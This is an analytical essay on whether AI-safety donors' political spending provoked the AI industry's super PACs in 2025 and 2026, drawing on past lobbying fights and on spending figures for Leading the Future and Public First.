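In the best-known American case of business counter-mobilization, companies in many industries expanded their political operations over a decade in response to new regulation. Between 1966 and 1972, Congress had passed major laws on car safety, air pollution, workplace safety and consumer products. *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), by the political scientist David Vogel, describes the companies' response. About 100 corporations had public affairs offices in Washington in 1968, and more than 500 did ten years later. The number of firms with registered lobbyists grew from 175 in 1971 to nearly 2,500 in 1982. The number of corporate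 political action committees grew from fewer than 300 in 1976 to more than 1,200 in 1980.

Chief executives of large companies founded the Business Roundtable in 1972 to lobby for them directly. By 1978, business groups had defeated a proposed consumer protection agency and a bill to strengthen unions, although Democrats controlled Congress and the White House.

Companies that had largely ignored Washington built their lobbying operations after Congress began imposing costs on them, so the new laws explain the buildup much better than the budgets of consumer and environmental groups, which were small. Ralph Nader, the most prominent consumer advocate, paid for much of his early work with a $425,000 settlement from General Motors, which had hired detectives to investigate him.

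Even the laws explain only part of the increase. Changes to campaign finance rules in 1974 and 1975 made it easier for companies to set up political action committees, so some of that growth would have happened anyway. Vogel also argued that business has more political influence when the public worries about the economy, as it did during the inflation and slow growth of the 1970s.

Advocates indirectly provoked part of the companies' reply by helping to pass the laws. But the companies would have faced the same costs, and had the same reason to organize, if advocates had spent half as much to pass them. AI safety donors should therefore expect a strong reply to a major legislative victory, even if they spend very little to win it.

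Soda lobbying followed a similar pattern. The industry's federal lobbying peaked in 2009, when Congress considered a tax on sugary drinks to help pay for health care reform, according to the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), which supports such taxes. The peak came years before Bloomberg's large gifts.

### Ballot measures and AI elections

A soda company can estimate what a tax of one cent per ounce would cost it, and a vote settles whether the city will impose the tax. An AI investor who helps defeat a candidate can be much less sure of the benefit, because the winner may support the same rules and one House seat rarely decides whether a bill passes. A company can also lobby the winner of a primary it stayed out of, but if it stays out of a tax vote, the tax usually passes. An industry's baseline spending should therefore be lower in elections than in ballot campaigns, and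 reform money could explain a larger share of the industry's total election spending.

The well-known cases are also a biased sample. People remember Richmond and San Francisco because the spending was so large, but a spokeswoman for the beverage association counted 43 soda tax proposals that local governments had rejected between 2008 and 2016. Bloomberg didn't choose his cities at random either, since a donor who wants results will pick places where a tax can pass, which is also where the industry has the most reason to spend.

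Tobacco and soda companies were also established businesses that could use polling and years of experience to judge when a fight was worth the money. Leading the Future depends on a16z and the Brockmans, who had much less experience with this kind of fight when they first gave in 2025. They may react more strongly to a rival's spending than Philip Morris did, or lose interest sooner.

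## Did safety money provoke the industry's super PACs of 2025?

Tobacco and soda companies based their spending mostly on the proposed tax and their chances of defeating it, and less on their opponents' budgets. The AI industry's large election committees appeared within a month of one another, in August and September 2025. State legislators had already introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year. Safety-aligned donors had also funded AI policy work for years, but had put little money into elections.

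### What safety-aligned donors had funded by August 2025

Their one large election effort came in 2022 and focused on preventing pandemics. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was then a leading donor to effective altruism, a charitable movement that supplied much of the early money for AI safety. He gave about $27 million to a super PAC called Protect Our Future. It spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former AI policy researcher running for a new House seat in Oregon, who lost the Democratic primary by a wide margin. FTX collapsed that November, which ended Bankman-Fried's giving.

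Most other safety money paid for research, training and advocacy. The largest institutional funder was Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

| Recipient | Donor and amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future, 2022 | Bankman-Fried, about $27M | Congressional elections |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2019 | Open Philanthropy, $55M over five years | Research for policymakers |
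| Future of Life Institute, 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, cryptocurrency valued at about $665M | Grants, research and advocacy |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service, 2022 | Open Philanthropy, nearly $3M | Fellowships in Congress and federal agencies |
| Center for AI Safety, 2022–23 | Open Philanthropy, more than $9M | Research and training |

Only the first row lists election money. The other recipients are charities or part of a university, so they can't support candidates and can do only limited lobbying. Their budgets also covered much more than US legislation. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, works in several countries and has spread Buterin's gift over many years.

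The safety side came closest to a major legislative victory in California in 2024. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying affiliate co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it over the objections of OpenAI, Meta and a16z, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

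A campaign for a bill can cost far less than a campaign for a candidate. OpenAI spent only $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024, according to the Brennan Center's *Money in Politics Roundup* (Massoglia, 2025). So safety-aligned donors could have alarmed the industry well before they spent much on elections.

### The launch of Leading the Future

Leading the Future announced its launch on August 25, 2025. It claimed more than $100 million in initial commitments in a statement reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Massoglia attributes $50 million of that to the founders of a16z and $50 million to the Brockmans. The network planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and to expand nationally in 2026. Its super PACs would support and oppose candidates, and its nonprofits would draft policy, score legislators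 and respond to what it called "misinformation and anti-innovation narratives."

The main super PAC had raised only about half of the announced sum by the end of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). A16z eventually gave all the money it had pledged, and the Brockmans gave half of theirs. Both made their pledges before Public First existed, so Public First can't have prompted either pledge, though it may have encouraged a16z to pay in full.

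The launch statement didn't name an opponent. The network's two leaders were a little more specific when they told the Wall Street Journal that they were up against a "vast force," which they accused of trying to "erect a patchwork of regulation." They called their own network "the counterforce" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the network would counter the case for regulation made by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent AI researchers who have warned about the risks of more powerful systems.

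Vlasto and Moffatt's description fits safety advocates, but it fits state legislators just as well, since only legislators can create a patchwork of laws. It doesn't show that the founders were responding to anyone's political spending.

### Meta's separate committees

Meta's first super PAC became public a day after Leading the Future launched. It would support California candidates of either party who favored lighter AI rules. Two of Meta's public policy executives would be its principal officers, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta launches super PAC focused on AI-friendly candidates*. Meta said it was forming the super PAC because "Sacramento's regulatory environment" could block progress on AI, according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*.

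Meta announced a second committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, on September 23 for state races around the country (Axios, *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*, 2025). In a statement to CIO Dive, Meta cited the more than 1,100 AI bills that state legislators had introduced in 2025. It listed three goals for the candidates it would support: promoting American technology companies, advocating for AI progress, and "putting parents in charge."

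The third goal suggests that Meta was worried about more than AI safety bills. Parental control is a central issue in disputes over children's use of social media, where Meta faced lawsuits and new state laws. *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*, from the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, reports that members of Congress were also asking about Meta's chatbot policies that August. Safety-aligned donors had little to do with most of these problems.

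Meta's committees are also useful evidence about Leading the Future. Meta had its own budget and strategists, yet it acted in the same weeks and gave state legislation, not safety donors' money, as its reason. A common cause would easily explain this. If safety donors' money had been the main provocation, Meta would have had good reason to mention it, because a story about rich donors trying to restrict American technology would have helped its case.

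### The example of Fairshake

In 2024, Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, showed how a single industry could use election money. It bought ads in both parties' races. The ads rarely mentioned crypto and were about subjects voters already cared about. The Los Angeles Times reports that the network put $133 million into congressional races that year and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000.

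The crypto industry's network spent early and heavily against a few critics. It spent about $10 million on ads against Katie Porter, a progressive Democrat who lost the primary for a California Senate seat. Another $40 million helped the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. The network also supported friendly Democrats, spending $10 million each on Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona. Even legislators it left alone could see that they might lose their seats if they opposed the industry and could receive support if they backed it.

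Fairshake's record overstates its influence on results. A super PAC can raise its success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway, and Brown lost in a state that Donald Trump carried by 11 points. But whether Fairshake had decided races mattered less to the network than whether politicians believed it had. Fairshake also kept raising money, and by October 2025 it held $141 million, more than it had spent in the 2024 election.

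Fairshake and Leading the Future share a strategist, Vlasto, and a leading donor, a16z. Massoglia reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $70 million to crypto super PACs for the 2024 elections, $20 million more than they later pledged for AI. Crypto's critics had no comparable super PAC, but federal regulators were suing crypto companies, and the industry wanted a friendlier Congress.

A16z's crypto giving is the best available estimate of what the firm would spend on AI without a rich opponent. Its interest in AI elections also predates 2025. In December 2023, Horowitz announced in a blog post that the firm would support candidates who shared its optimism about technology, including AI, and oppose those who wanted to restrict it. Most of a16z's $50 million therefore looks like money the firm would have spent anyway.

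The Brockmans had never given anywhere near $50 million to politics, so their earlier giving can't provide a baseline, and something in 2025 must have changed their minds. They may have admired Fairshake's success, felt threatened by particular bills, or trusted a16z's judgment about where to give. Nothing they have published establishes the reason.

Imitation of Fairshake explains how Leading the Future was organized better than it explains why its donors cared about AI policy. It also doesn't account for every choice the network made. In North Carolina, Leading the Future planned to spend half a million dollars on Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, although Fairshake had spent $2.3 million supporting her Democratic opponent in 2024.

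### State bills and the failed moratorium

The industry had suffered its worst defeat in Congress eight weeks before the launch, when the Senate voted on July 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. OpenAI and a16z had both supported the moratorium. Without it, companies had to deal with state bills one at a time, and "busy state houses," as Axios put it that September, were now the technology companies' biggest problem.

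Two of Leading the Future's four starting states fit this explanation closely. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor had not yet signed or vetoed it. California was considering SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September. Ohio fits less well because it had no comparable bill close to passing. It had a Senate race in 2026, however, and Fairshake had won its best-known victory there.

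The outside experts CIO Dive asked about Meta's second committee also pointed to state legislation. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation said state laws were "becoming a real threat to AI companies." Lucas Hansen, founder of the nonprofit CivAI, found the industry's reaction "a bit surprising" because the proposed requirements weren't strict. He thought companies were preparing for "much bigger asks" later. If he is right, the size of the industry's response depended more on the bills it expected than on those already proposed.

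The planning may have begun before the Senate vote, because eight weeks is a short time to recruit donors and strategists for a network of this kind. A Wikipedia summary reprinted by the Washington Times describes earlier talks between Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, but does not date them. If the talks began in the spring, the defeat may have increased the pledges without prompting them. The talks would still be explained by the state bills, which legislators had been introducing since January.

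Safety-aligned donors contributed to the moratorium's defeat, but the result probably didn't depend on them. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups also opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove it, was worried about children online and her state's musicians. Massoglia notes that the moratorium would have blocked state laws on discrimination, the manipulation of minors and disclosure to consumers. An industry that wanted to stop all of these laws had reason to organize even if nobody had worried about catastrophic risks.

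### A friendly White House

Trump revoked President Biden's main AI safety order when he took office in January 2025. In July he published an AI Action Plan with more than 90 federal actions, most of which favored the industry. By then AI companies and executives had been giving him money for months. Altman, Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to his inauguration, and another company that Altman co-founded gave $5 million to Trump's main super PAC. According to the Campaign Legal Center, the industry then turned to Congress.

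Telecomlive's *Rise of AI lobby in Silicon Valley*, a short trade-press item, likewise describes the investors behind the new super PACs as "encouraged by President Trump's friendliness." The Brockmans' other giving fits this account, since in 2025 they gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, which wasn't a fund for fighting AI safety advocates.

But having a sympathetic president doesn't obviously give the industry a reason to raise a larger election fund. He could veto federal rules the industry disliked, so it had less to fear from Congress than under a hostile president. His support mattered mainly for the industry's own bill, which would override state rules. Trump was willing to sign such a law, so the remaining obstacle was Congress, and electing new members could help the bill pass. That would explain why donors wanted to spend $100 million on congressional races even though the president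 was already on their side.

According to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, White House officials were displeased by donations to Leading the Future, which had hired a former aide to the Democratic Senate leader and planned to help candidates in both parties. In March 2026 Sacks instead endorsed Innovation Council Action, which promised to spend $100 million. The president's friendliness to the industry made donating to Leading the Future look more worthwhile, but it seems unlikely that his staff asked for the donations.

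### How much earlier safety advocacy contributed

Safety money may still have helped provoke the super PACs. Some of the state bills that alarmed the industry, especially SB 1047, existed partly because safety groups had worked for them. If the industry was responding to those bills, it was partly responding to the donors who paid for that work.

The SB 1047 fight is the best candidate for this kind of provocation. It set several of the industry's later donors against safety groups a year before Leading the Future launched, and the bill failed only because the governor vetoed it. Industry strategists could reasonably have expected a similar bill to pass somewhere else. Two did pass in 2025, in New York and California, both with support from safety groups.

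Still, those few bills were a tiny share of the 1,100 that Meta complained about. Most of the others covered subjects such as deepfakes, hiring and government use of AI, and would have existed without any safety-aligned donor. The sponsors of the bills on the largest models also had their own reasons for wanting them. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, had been regulating technology companies for years. With less safety funding, there might have been fewer or weaker bills, but it's hard to believe there would have been none.

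The industry may also have been responding to safety spending it expected. By mid-2025, anyone who followed the field knew that Anthropic's staff were becoming very rich and that Bankman-Fried had once put tens of millions of dollars into House races. The industry's super PAC network raised $100 million before any rival appeared and announced the total at once, which is what it would do if it wanted to discourage safety donors from entering. But Fairshake did the same with no comparable rival to deter. In its launch statement, the AI network claimed to be the first of its kind and didn't mention expected opposition money, so this explanation remains a guess.

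If safety-aligned donors had funded no policy work since 2019, a16z would probably still have started an AI super PAC by 2026. It had the money, the strategists, a successful model to copy and many state bills to fight. It is less clear whether the Brockmans would still have given their $25 million. If SB 1047 and its successors persuaded them to give, as much as a third of the network's disclosed money could be an indirect response to safety advocacy. That is close to an upper limit, since the Brockmans had other reasons to give and the bills had other supporters.

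### Public First as a reply

The order in which the two sides moved is much clearer than their motives.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | Senate removes the moratorium on state AI laws |
| August 25 | Leading the Future announces more than $100M in commitments |
| August 26 | Meta's California committee becomes public |
| September 12 | The Brockmans give Leading the Future $25M |
| September 23 | Meta announces its national committee for state races |
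| Late November | Carson and Stewart announce Public First |
| February 2026 | Anthropic announces its first gift to Public First Action |

When Leading the Future launched, no safety super PAC of comparable size was active in the 2026 election cycle, so the group can't have been matching one. Anyone claiming that safety donors started the super PAC race would have to rely on the 2022 election, when a crypto executive provided the money and the cause was pandemic prevention.

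The evidence that Leading the Future provoked Public First is stronger than any evidence of the reverse. Carson told the Los Angeles Times that his side had to engage because his opponents were trying to "replay the crypto battle," and he called Leading the Future "the forcing function." A National Review report, quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *New bipartisan super PAC network aims to put the brakes on AI*, described his network from the start as a way to counter the industry's $100 million. Citation Needed also says Public First's founders created it in response.

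Carson has an interest in presenting his group as defensive, just as Bloomberg's adviser did in the soda tax fights. He already led a policy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and some safety-aligned donors would probably have returned to elections by 2028 anyway. But his account fits the dates, and his group copied its rival's structure.

Public First reportedly planned to spend between $50 million and $100 million in 2026. If that plan was entirely a response to Leading the Future, it amounted to between 50 cents and a dollar for each dollar in Leading the Future's launch announcement. Disclosed funding came more slowly. Public First's super PAC disclosed no donors in 2025, and one of its affiliates reported $50,000, which came from the network's own nonprofit. The industry's network had disclosed about a thousand times that amount.

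If Leading the Future's founders hoped that their war chest would deter safety-aligned donors, it failed within three months. Under Tullock's model, either these donors valued the outcome at more than $100 million, or they correctly doubted that Leading the Future would spend everything it had announced.

### The debate over entering elections

Bankman-Fried's failure in Oregon had given people in AI safety good reason to be wary of elections. A candidate few voters knew had lost a House primary despite more than $10 million in support, and the source of the money became an issue in the race. Policy groups also relied on working with both parties, and legislators are unlikely to give much help to a donor who has paid for ads against them.

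Some people were again arguing for election donations before Public First existed. In October 2025, Eric Neyman published *Consider donating to Alex Bores* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He called donating to Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, one of the best opportunities he had ever encountered. But he warned that political donations are public and could affect donors' careers. That risk is greater in AI safety than in most causes because many likely donors hope to work in government, perhaps for an administration of the other party.

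Leading the Future's launch strengthened the case for safety advocates to spend on elections, because staying out would now leave the industry unopposed. Daniel Eth, who writes about AI policy, had concluded that without some change the AI industry would gain the kind of political dominance crypto had. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, he welcomed Public First's new network and argued that it could succeed with less money than Leading the Future.

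He argued in part that political money has diminishing returns. The first ads for an unknown candidate tell voters who the candidate is, and later ads try to persuade voters who already know. Each side will also fund its most important races first. A network with $50 million should therefore have more than half the effect of one with $100 million.

Eth also expected public opinion to help. Polls showed that voters in both parties wanted more AI regulation, and he thought most politicians privately agreed with them. Before Public First existed, a politician who followed the voters risked an expensive opposition campaign funded by the industry's donors. With large donors on both sides, siding with the public would be safer. He added that Public First had a narrower agenda than its rival, which might also have to spend money on fights over data centers and energy.

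His most unusual argument was that Leading the Future's money would also help the safety side. When two large super PACs fight over AI, the news media cover the fight, more voters think about AI, and politicians give more attention to what voters want. But both networks were following Fairshake's method of running ads that avoid the sponsor's issue, so the attention would have to come from news coverage, and many primary voters would see the ads without reading about who paid for them.

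Eth thought politicians had always known that AI companies could spend heavily and would be more surprised that anyone could oppose them. He predicted that if Public First spent half as much as the industry, politicians would focus on the size of that share rather than the gap. He suggested that Public First's donors match Leading the Future dollar for dollar, since the donors could afford it and the industry had moved first.

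He compared Public First's plans with a rival budget of about $100 million but didn't consider whether those plans would cause the rival budget to grow. His conclusion could still hold if it grew somewhat, because diminishing returns apply to the industry's extra dollars as well. It would be less likely to hold if a larger safety campaign brought in the companies that had stayed out, such as Google and Microsoft.

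## What the industry did when safety spending grew in 2026

Safety-aligned donors' money for the 2026 elections grew from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars within a few months. This growth tested Eth's assumption that the industry's budget was fixed.

Donors gave Leading the Future little new disclosed money as safety spending grew. Its main committee had received about $75 million by the end of March 2026, but it received less than $1 million over the next six months, when most of the safety side's election money arrived. The network spent heavily in one New York primary, where Public First was spending even more, and then largely stayed out of contested races in November.

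| Date in 2026 | Safety side | Industry side |
|---|---|---|
| February 12 | Anthropic announces $20M for Public First Action | |
| February 19 | Public First enters New York's 12th district with $450,000 for Alex Bores | Has already spent $1.1M against him |
| By March 31 | | a16z gives its second $25M; the Brockmans' second $25M does not arrive |
| June | Public First Action says it has raised more than $80M | Greg Brockman tells OpenAI staff he has no plans to give more |
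| June 23 | Bores loses despite $13M to $15M of support | Has spent about $8M against him |
| July 21 | Anthropic announces another $20M | |
| August 31 | | Build American AI's campaign for data centers becomes public |
| September 30 | | The press reports Brockman's decision |
| Mid-October | | Ron Conway says he will not give again |
| November 3 | Almost no direct spending on the general election | About $10M on the general election |

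### Anthropic's two gifts

In February, Anthropic presented its first gift, $20 million to Public First Action, as a response to the industry's political spending. It complained that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose" efforts to organize support for AI safeguards. It did not say whether Public First Action could use the money for campaign ads.

When Anthropic described its restriction on election use to Transformer in April, it mentioned only federal elections. In July, it also included state and local ones. It is unclear whether the first gift's terms covered state and local elections from the start.

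The confusion over the first gift allows a rough test of whether safety money provokes industry spending. For two months, industry strategists had good reason to think that Anthropic was paying for election ads and could easily pay for more. If the prospect of safety money provoked the industry's donors, they should have made new pledges in that time.

There is weak evidence that the industry increased its spending in response. Leading the Future's claimed funding rose from $125 million to more than $140 million by mid-April. But the only large gift it disclosed for the first quarter was $25 million from a16z, which the firm had pledged the previous August. The Brockmans' second $25 million was due in the same quarter and never came. Anthropic's apparent entry into election spending therefore prompted at most about $15 million in pledges, and no filing shows that anyone paid them.

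### Who raised money first

The industry's network raised its money two or three quarters before its rival did.

| Period | Leading the Future's main committee received | Public First's three committees received |
|---|---|---|
| August to December 2025 | $50.1M | $0.05M |
| January to March 2026 | $25M | At least $5.5M |
| April to June 2026 | Under $1M | At least $13M |

The last row draws on two summaries of the filings. Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* puts Leading the Future's receipts at $75.98 million through October 14, which means it took in less than $1 million after March. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Public First's main committee raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and that Public First Action gave nearly $10 million more to the network's Democratic committee.

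Industry donors may have worried about the safety side's spending even though they gave no new money. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $10 million each to its Democratic and Republican committees, while Public First's three committees had about $2.1 million between them. Even a worried donor who saw those balances had no reason to give Leading the Future more. How the network used the money it already had is therefore better evidence of the industry's response than the lack of new donations.

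Public First's nonprofit had far more money than its super PACs. In June it announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million. If so, other donors had supplied more than $60 million, and Anthropic's July gift brought the total above $100 million. Scripps News later reported that Anthropic had supplied half of $80 million, but it may have combined the June total with the July gift.

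The $80 million is Public First Action's own figure. Carson has said its donors include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office.

The group's organizers attributed the June surge to a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates who favored AI regulation. Fundraisers have a reason to describe their success this way. But if the backlash accounted for even half of the $20 million, Leading the Future provoked more funding for its opponents in ten days than it spent against Bores.

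### The race in New York's 12th district

Bores was running for Jerry Nadler's House seat in Manhattan. As the sponsor of the RAISE Act, he was Leading the Future's top target. By February 19 the network had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages attacking him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). That day Public First's Democratic committee entered the race with $450,000 to support Bores.

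Public First spent most of its money late. By mid-April its committees had spent $3.48 million on all races, including more than $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina, which left at most about $1.9 million for Bores. By Bores's primary on June 23, Public First had spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

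Those two figures add up to about $23 million, but Sledge, using FEC records, counts $21.3 million spent by the two networks to support or oppose Bores. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million leaves $13.2 million for Public First, which fits the filings better than $15 million does. Public First's Democratic committee reported $16 million of independent expenditures for the cycle, and less than $14.4 million of that was left for Bores and every other Democrat after the money for Foushee. It also received about $13.3 million from the rest of the network in the second quarter. The $15 million figure may include issue ads or other costs that don't count as independent expenditures.

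After Public First entered the race, Leading the Future spent about $7 million more. If it would otherwise have stopped at $1.1 million, each dollar of Public First's $13.2 million provoked about 53 cents in response. The true figure is probably much lower, because Leading the Future had made Bores its top target and was unlikely to stop spending four months before the primary.

The same calculation in the other direction gives $1.63 of safety money for each industry dollar. That is also too high, because safety-aligned donors had their own reasons to support the RAISE Act's author, and Neyman was urging them to do so in October 2025. Still, the industry spent first in this race and the safety side spent more, as one would expect if the safety side was responding to the industry more than the industry was responding to it.

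Public First's spending in New York also did not protect other candidates by using up Leading the Future's money. The contest accounted for about 30 percent of the industry network's spending on primaries and more than half of all the independent expenditures Public First reported in 2026. A week later, the industry's network still had $31.5 million left.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. The industry had spent $8 million opposing one supporter of strict rules, and another had won. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, on why the industry might still have thought the money well spent. She said that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI regulation, and that a major purpose of the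 super PACs was to send a message to other candidates.

The message probably did not work. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded from that week's primaries that challenging the industry wasn't politically toxic. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won his state senate primary after campaigning against AI super PAC money and resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill.

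Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Some of his rise must have had other causes, since Public First was also buying millions of dollars of ads for him. If Calvin is right about the backlash, the industry's spending hurt Bores less than one would expect from the amount spent, and some of it may have helped him.

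### Brockman and Conway stop giving

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. The second gift had not arrived by the end of June, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that he had "no plans to donate more at this time." He said he felt terrible that the super PAC had become such a distraction for them. The message became public on September 30, at least three months after he sent it.

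OpenAI employees had criticized Brockman's giving as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation. Ten days before his message, OpenAI published a post saying that no outside political group spoke for it. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance.

NDTV Profit connects Brockman's withdrawal to employees' anger after the Bores race. That anger can't explain why the money hadn't arrived by March, although the attacks on Bores had begun by then. Brockman may already have had doubts. In a May interview, he said he didn't agree with all of Leading the Future's spending decisions.

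His message is better evidence of his motives than a public statement would be, because he wrote it for colleagues and never announced the decision. But he was also trying to calm them, so he may have overstated how much their feelings mattered to him.

The employees objected to what Leading the Future was doing with their president's money, and they would probably have objected even if no super PAC had backed Bores. Brockman might well have kept his $25 million even if Public First had stayed out, though its spending could have contributed by making the New York race more prominent.

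Conway, a Democrat, seems to have quit out of party loyalty, since he was starting a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. His departure cost Leading the Future little money, but it made it harder for the network to present itself as bipartisan just before Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

A16z kept its pledge, and its founders continued to donate elsewhere. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million during the cycle, mainly to Republicans.

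### What the networks spent in the general election

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. In the last weeks of the campaign, as the seat began to look vulnerable, American Mission and the new committee Building the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican incumbent, Darline Graham, who lost. If WIRED's total includes both committees, this race accounted for nearly half of it.

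Public First withdrew even more completely from direct spending on candidates. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, relaying a TechCrunch report. Sledge's total for both networks' primary spending was $50.7 million, which leaves about $23.3 million for Public First. It reported $23.4 million in independent expenditures for the whole cycle, only about $0.1 million more.

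| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported after the election | At least $54M | More than $63M, by its own count |
| Independent expenditures | $37.3M | $23.4M |
| In primaries | $27.4M | About $23.3M |
| In the general election | About $10M | Close to zero |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Which side spent more depends on which row of the table you compare. The $40 million gap between Public First's two totals probably includes issue ads and $3 million that it gave to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who won a House seat. The industry's $54 million may be everything its committees paid out. Its main committee alone had paid out $52.16 million by October 14, but $47 million of that went to other committees, which may not have spent it all.

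The industry's payments are also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny, summarizing Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this violates federal disclosure rules.

Smaller groups added to the safety side's spending. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against two House candidates, both of whom lost. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that wanted new limits on AI and data centers, spent $6.5 million on candidates who favored more regulation, according to Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*. The table omits these groups, as well as Meta's state committees and Build American AI on the industry side.

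### Why the win rates say little

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of their races and Public First's won 59 percent. When NDTV Profit published these counts, two of Leading the Future's races had no declared winner, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi.

The difference mostly reflects which candidates each network chose to support. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that AI super PACs usually back incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. A network that supports 40 incumbents with a 98 percent chance of winning each and eight challengers with a 25 percent chance each should expect about 41 wins out of 48, even if its money has no effect.

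The networks' records also depended on their candidates' party. Republicans lost badly across the country, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost. A network that had spent a larger share of its money on Democrats would have a better record, even if it hadn't persuaded any more voters.

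Leading the Future's count of 41 wins out of 48 covers only candidates it supported, so it leaves out the group's most expensive race, in New York, where it was trying to defeat a candidate. The count also doesn't measure policy, since winners like McAdams may still vote for strict rules.

### Why the industry held back

Leading the Future could have spent much more in the fall, since it ended the cycle with more than $20 million left. Safety spending may have deterred it, and so reduced industry spending instead of provoking more. Several other causes could also explain why it held back.

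In the fall, Public First spent almost nothing directly on candidates and was absent from nearly all contested races, but Leading the Future stayed out of most of those races too. If Public First's money had scared it off, Leading the Future should have looked for races like these. It may have feared that Public First would follow it in, as it had in New York, with some of the $80 million Public First claimed to have raised. But nobody at Leading the Future has said so, and deterrence does not explain why Public First also pulled back.

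Both networks would have pulled back if they simply thought money had more effect in primaries. According to TechCrunch, Leading the Future thought so, because primary ads help make candidates known and shape their positions on AI. A few million dollars can matter a great deal in a primary, but in November it competes with spending by party committees like the Republican-aligned Senate Leadership Fund, which spent more than $558 million in 2026. A network that wants support from both parties also has a reason to avoid races that could decide which party controls Congress.

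The cryptocurrency industry, by contrast, spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won anyway. Its network, Fairshake, shares a strategist and a leading donor with Leading the Future, so it can't have been obvious to everyone involved that money achieves little in general elections. Something specific to AI therefore probably made Leading the Future more cautious.

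Anger over data centers is the most likely explanation. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data center buildout. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3. An AI super PAC that openly joined a close race might have driven voters away from the candidate it supported.

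The industry's own spending supports this explanation. While Leading the Future's super PACs held back, its nonprofit, Build American AI, began campaigning on data centers. *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (Curi, 2026) described the campaign as supporters' answer to a backlash that was becoming a defining issue of the midterms. The group said it had $50 million for such campaigns, according to *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026).

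If it spends the full $50 million, that will be more than the network's super PACs reported spending on candidates in total. The television ads that Truthdig found by late October cost only about a tenth of the $50 million. It is also unclear whether the money was new, since it could account for most of the $64 million gap between what Leading the Future said it had raised and what its super PACs disclosed.

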